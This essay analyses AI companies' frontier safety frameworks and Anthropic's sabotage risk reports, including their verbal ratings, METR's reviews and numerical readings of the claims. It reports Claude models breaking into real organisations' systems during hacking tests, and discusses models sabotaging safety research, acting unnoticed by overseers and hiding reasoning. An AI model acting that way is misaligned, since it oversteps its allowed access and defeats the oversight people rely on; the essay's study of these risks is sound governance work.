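AI companies were using ability thresholds before the Code existed. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most use "if-then" rules, which require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI.

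OpenAI had one of the few numerical thresholds. It applied to AI that could speed up the company's own research so much that, for several months, a model generation's worth of progress took a fifth as long as in 2024. Other companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help is meaningful.

SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for a topic the company didn't mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Scores were especially low for risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept.

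| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Likelihood it would accept | Score for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Listed outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | Not stated | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | 16% |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Not stated | 13% |
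| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated | Under 10% |

None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Without the probability, readers can't tell which company is stricter, even though xAI's figure is 100 deaths and OpenAI's is thousands. A company that accepted a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths would be less strict than one that accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance of 5,000 deaths, because it would be accepting ten expected deaths rather than 0.05.

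The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do or how well it works. Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, using an earlier proposal that favours explicit tolerances. A company that thinks such numbers are meaningless for AI will therefore score badly however careful it is. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Small differences in the scores therefore deserve little weight, but anyone can check in the documents that the accepted likelihoods are missing. Some of the frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

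### Should there be a numerical limit?

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. A stated limit also makes it easier for critics to notice when a company lowers its standards. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific ability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published the next month, left them out.

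A limit on total risk would also close a gap in rules that let a company consider how much risk it adds to what its competitors have already created. The versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that SaferAI examined allowed this. Suppose the first company to release a certain kind of model raises the yearly chance of a disaster to 1%. Four others can then release similar models and each argue, perhaps correctly, that they add almost nothing. A limit of 0.1% on the total would have ruled out the first release. Once that release has happened, though, one competitor holding back reduces the risk very little, so the limit works only if it binds everyone.

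The main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can tell whether a company has met one. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts, for example, ran from 0.005% to 1%. A company that promised to stay below 0.1% could meet that limit by choosing forecasters who gave low estimates. Cohere left some risks out of its framework partly because it considered research on their likelihood immature. Google DeepMind set no criteria for accepting the risk of AI pursuing goals of its own because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

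Ability thresholds are much easier to check because two laboratories can run the same test and compare scores. But a company can also make a model look less able by testing it half-heartedly, and ability is only one part of a risk. A model that only 100 vetted companies can use and a model that anyone can download may have the same score but very different chances of causing harm. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as the skills of attackers.

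Choosing an ability threshold also requires a view about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a company will accept one successful attack every 1,000 years. It expects people to attempt two attacks a year with its model and 1% of them to succeed without safeguards, or one success every 50 years. The safeguards then have to block 95% of the attempts. If there are 20 attempts a year, they have to block 99.5%, and if there is one every five years, they have to block only 50%.

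The calculation turns the company's tolerance into a requirement that testers can check, and it shows that the number of attackers is the assumption most worth investigating. A company that wanted a tenfold safety margin on that number would aim for 99.5%. None of the frameworks sets a measurable standard like this for safeguards against misuse. The calculation can't show that the true risk is below one in 1,000 years, so a numerical tolerance is more useful for designing safeguards than for certifying that a model is safe.

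Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company that writes "acceptable" instead of "below 0.1%" can decide later what it meant, which leaves regulators without a clear standard to enforce.

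## Anthropic's risk reports: "very low" and "low" in place of numbers

A company that sets no numerical limit on a risk can still publish its judgement of the risk, so that outsiders can see when the judgement changes. Anthropic does this for the risk that misaligned actions by its Claude models, meaning actions that go against their developers' intentions, will contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, tamper with AI safety research. Anthropic called this risk "very low" in October 2025 and "low" in August 2026. Outsiders can tell that its estimate of the risk rose, but not by how much.

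*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first rating as practice for requirements that the company's safety policy might later impose. Later reports rated newer models.

| Published | Models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
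| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | "low" |

### What the words refer to

In the full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it gave no number because it didn't think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but "very low" is also a claim about the size of the risk. Climate scientists who understood a process that poorly would have to describe the evidence and leave out the likelihood. If Anthropic's staff disagreed, the company could have published the range of their estimates.

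The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the August report's definitions in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to him, Anthropic calls misalignment "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, "context-dependent" if it appears in so few that training and tests could miss it, and "known" if there is reason to think it exists. He lists no definition of "low", "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic does give exact figures for other things. For example, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers.

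The ratings also don't specify a time period. The pilot rating covers the risk from deploying a model, which a company may use for a few months or for years. The event being rated has also changed slightly, from nine routes to catastrophe in the pilot to eight in the August report, which leaves out leaks that harm the developer. This probably makes little difference, because Anthropic had described leaks as the route furthest from direct catastrophe.

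Anthropic has published no rule for what it must do when its rating changes. The pilot rating had no consequences under the company's policy, because Opus 4 hadn't reached the ability threshold at which such a report would count. Anthropic later committed to writing a report for every leading model more capable than Opus 4.5, but that commitment doesn't require it to keep the risk below a particular level. It came closest to stating a limit in the Mythos Preview report, where it wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards "to keep risks low". If the aim is "low", the August rating still meets it, but the next higher rating wouldn't.

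### Why the rating changed

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still called it "very low". Readers learned of the rise only because the company added that the risk was higher than before.

In August, Anthropic changed its risk level from "very low" to "low", but it's unclear how much its estimate changed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument led to "very low", and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Both explanations can be true, since the incidents were a reason to trust the argument less.

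In these incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and, it said, never tried to hide what they had done.

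Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. So when Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low" in February, it didn't know that a version of the model had broken into a real system the month before. That knowledge might not have changed the rating, but an assessor who relies on a clean record needs to know how thoroughly it has been searched for incidents.

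Greater uncertainty about an argument can justify a higher risk rating even if the argument's conclusion stays the same. By Ord and colleagues' formula, if an argument puts the risk at 0.01% but the risk would be 1% if the argument were flawed, raising the chance of a flaw from 5% to 20% raises the overall risk from about 0.06% to 0.21%. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic on this point, and would have rated the risk "low" even if he had accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims, because he thinks the whole model of the risk could be wrong.

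But readers can't tell from a single word whether the company thinks a catastrophe has become more likely or is only less sure of its reasoning. The first might call for stronger safeguards, and the second for more research. Climate scientists avoid this problem by rating likelihood and confidence separately. A rating such as "very low, with less confidence than in February" would have been more informative than "low".

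### From eight claims to one word

The August report is more systematic than the pilot. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that nothing prevents, and divides it by the kind of misalignment that causes it. For each kind,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented.

The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on the inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supplies eight claims, most of them rated in words.

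| | Subject of the claim | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can do a lot without their overseers noticing | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment exists | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | "low" |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 would be mitigated | "likely" |
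| 6 | Catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 would be mitigated | "somewhat likely" |
| 7 | The list of routes to catastrophe | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody builds in deliberately | "low" |

The table below replaces the words with two sets of numbers to show how much the words leave open. Harm here means the chance of one catastrophe, and "mitigated" is treated as "prevented". The claims include no rating of the chance that the misalignment in claim 3 would lead to a catastrophe if it existed, so that row is a guess.

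| | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0.1% | 1% |
| "Likely" to be prevented | 90% | 70% |
| "Very unlikely" | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the misalignment in claim 3 exists | 10% | 50% |
| "Somewhat likely" to be prevented | 70% | 60% |
| **Resulting risk** | | |
| Known misalignment | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.03% | 2% |
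| Subtotal | 0.05% | 2.6% |
| Deliberately built in | 0.1% | 1% |
| Total | 0.15% | 3.6% |

The numbers in each column are defensible readings of the words, yet one column's total is 24 times the other's. Both figures for "very unlikely", for example, fit the climate scientists' definition.

Whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from its claims also depends on the reading. The lower subtotal is half of what counts as "low", so "very low" is a fair description, but the higher subtotal is more than twice what counts as "low". Part of this gap comes from the guessed row, but even if that row were 10% instead of 50%, the higher subtotal would be 1%, which is "low" rather than "very low".

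Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a new safeguard would halve the total risk. The safeguard would be worth $0.75 billion under the lower reading and $18 billion under the higher one. Anthropic's wording is precise enough to justify spending $500 million on it, but not to decide whether to spend $5 billion.

Mowshowitz points out that claim 8 alone keeps the overall rating from being better than "low". If the risk from deliberately built-in misalignment is low, a total that includes it can't be very low, whatever happened in the hacking tests. That makes it even harder to say how much of the change since February was due to the incidents.

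Mowshowitz rejects claim 7. A company that has prepared for eight routes to catastrophe will naturally find those eight well covered, but that is little evidence about routes it didn't think of. Anthropic also limits this part of the report to harm that a model causes on purpose. Mowshowitz contrasts this with recent failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. He thinks most of the harm there was incidental. The sum therefore needs another line for everything the list leaves out, like the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed for reactors.

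### Whether the claims are independent

Claim 3 contributes most to the subtotal in both readings, and Anthropic supports it with four arguments. Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely" on each of two grounds: experience with earlier models and tests of the new models' behaviour. It judges it only "somewhat unlikely" on each of the other two: experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, and the training that the new models received. From all four together, Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

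Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Say that "unlikely" means 30% and "somewhat unlikely" means 45%, each being the probability someone would reach from even odds with that argument alone. As odds, these are 3 to 7 and 9 to 11. Multiplying the odds for all four arguments gives

(3/7)² × (9/11)² ≈ 0.12,

or a probability of about 11%. If "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, the same calculation gives 0.2%. But if all four arguments rely on the same evidence, the result is no stronger than the best of them, which is 30% or 10%. The step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" requires at least some independence, and the words don't show how much Anthropic assumed.

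According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. A model that could act without its overseers noticing would look harmless both in tests and in daily use. The arguments therefore share a dependence on claim 1, much as two reactor pumps can depend on the same power supply.

Claims 3 and 6 are also linked. Pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped the company's checks, so Mowshowitz doubts that other safeguards would stop the harm. If they stopped none of it, the subtotal in the lower reading would rise from 0.05% to 0.12%, above the 0.1% that counts as "low" in that reading.

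A lack of reported incidents is more reassuring the more likely it is that someone would have noticed one. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a dangerous tendency, and nobody reports any sign of it.

| Chance that someone would have noticed by now | Probability of the tendency after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% |

The hacking incidents are evidence about that chance. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic found the first three only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 test records. That review missed the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A clean record after such a search is much better evidence than an apparently clean record that nobody has checked, at least for the kind of incident the search was designed to find.

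### What METR agreed with

METR, which published Righetti's lessons from the laboratory trial, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) checks the pilot claim by claim. METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's view that each of the nine routes added little risk. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

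METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without this being obvious in the tests. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR still thought such reasoning was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

In 2025, the model's weakness was a good argument for a "very low" rating. Anthropic's first claim in the pilot was that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and none of the eight claims in the August report relies on models being bad at long tasks. The rating stayed at "very low" for months while one of the original reasons for it was ceasing to apply.

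METR also used the two ratings interchangeably. In its 2025 review, it called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" further on. Ten months later, the difference between those words was the main news about Anthropic's August report. A reader who knows only that METR now agrees the risk is "low" can't tell whether METR thinks the risk has risen.

METR's 2025 review improved the argument. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original issues. METR also asked Anthropic to make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Anthropic could do this without giving any numerical estimates.

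The later reviews differed in how much METR could see. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined the February and March versions of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the March version, found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would help in places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review but made no cuts, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

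"Low" is such a broad word that reviewers can accept it as the result even if they doubt the method. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.05% and someone who thinks it is 1% could both sign a review that agrees the risk is low. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check whether its claims support its conclusion, but they can't find an incident that the company missed. Anthropic came across the records containing the fourth hacking incident while gathering material to share with METR, so preparing to give outsiders wider access exposed a gap before they began to read.

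METR had far more non-public data for another part of the August report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful to an outsider than the agreement because the two sides can argue about whether the evidence meets a written threshold, whereas "low" has no written boundary.

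### What a safety case would add

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways use safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "the chance of a fatal accident is below one in a million per year". The engineers keep dividing it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a reviewer can check. The reviewer can reject the case by showing that a piece of evidence is wrong, or that the smaller claims could all be true while the main one is false.

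Anthropic's August report has much of this structure, with claims, sub-claims and a section on limitations. But a safety case also has to include a limit on acceptable risk and the reasons for it. Calling the risk "low" doesn't show that it is low enough. That depends on the benefits, the alternatives, and whether "low" means 0.15% or 3.6%.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks plans for outsiders to audit AI companies' safety are premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The August report partly meets her first complaint because its claims are structured, but they aren't falsifiable. If one of Anthropic's models caused a serious accident next year, the company could maintain that the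 risk had been low, and no one could prove otherwise.

Numbers wouldn't remove this difficulty, since a single accident is also compatible with a 0.15% risk. But they would let readers check whether the claims together support the conclusion and compare one report with the next. However, people would probably repeat a figure such as 0.15% without its error margin, and Anthropic's staff would have had to guess it.

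The public did learn something from the change of word. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic gave up "very low" even though it had an argument for keeping it, which a company concerned only with its image wouldn't have done. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most coverage led with the new rating, but argues that the most serious disclosure was about chemical and biological weapons. A one-word change is easy to report and can draw attention away from facts that have no rating.

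Anthropic could keep the terms "very low" and "low" but add a time period, a rough probability range, a separate statement of confidence, and the evidence that would raise or lower the rating. The range could be as wide as 0.1% to 4% over the next year. That would be too vague for many decisions, but readers could at least tell which decisions the company's assessment can't settle.
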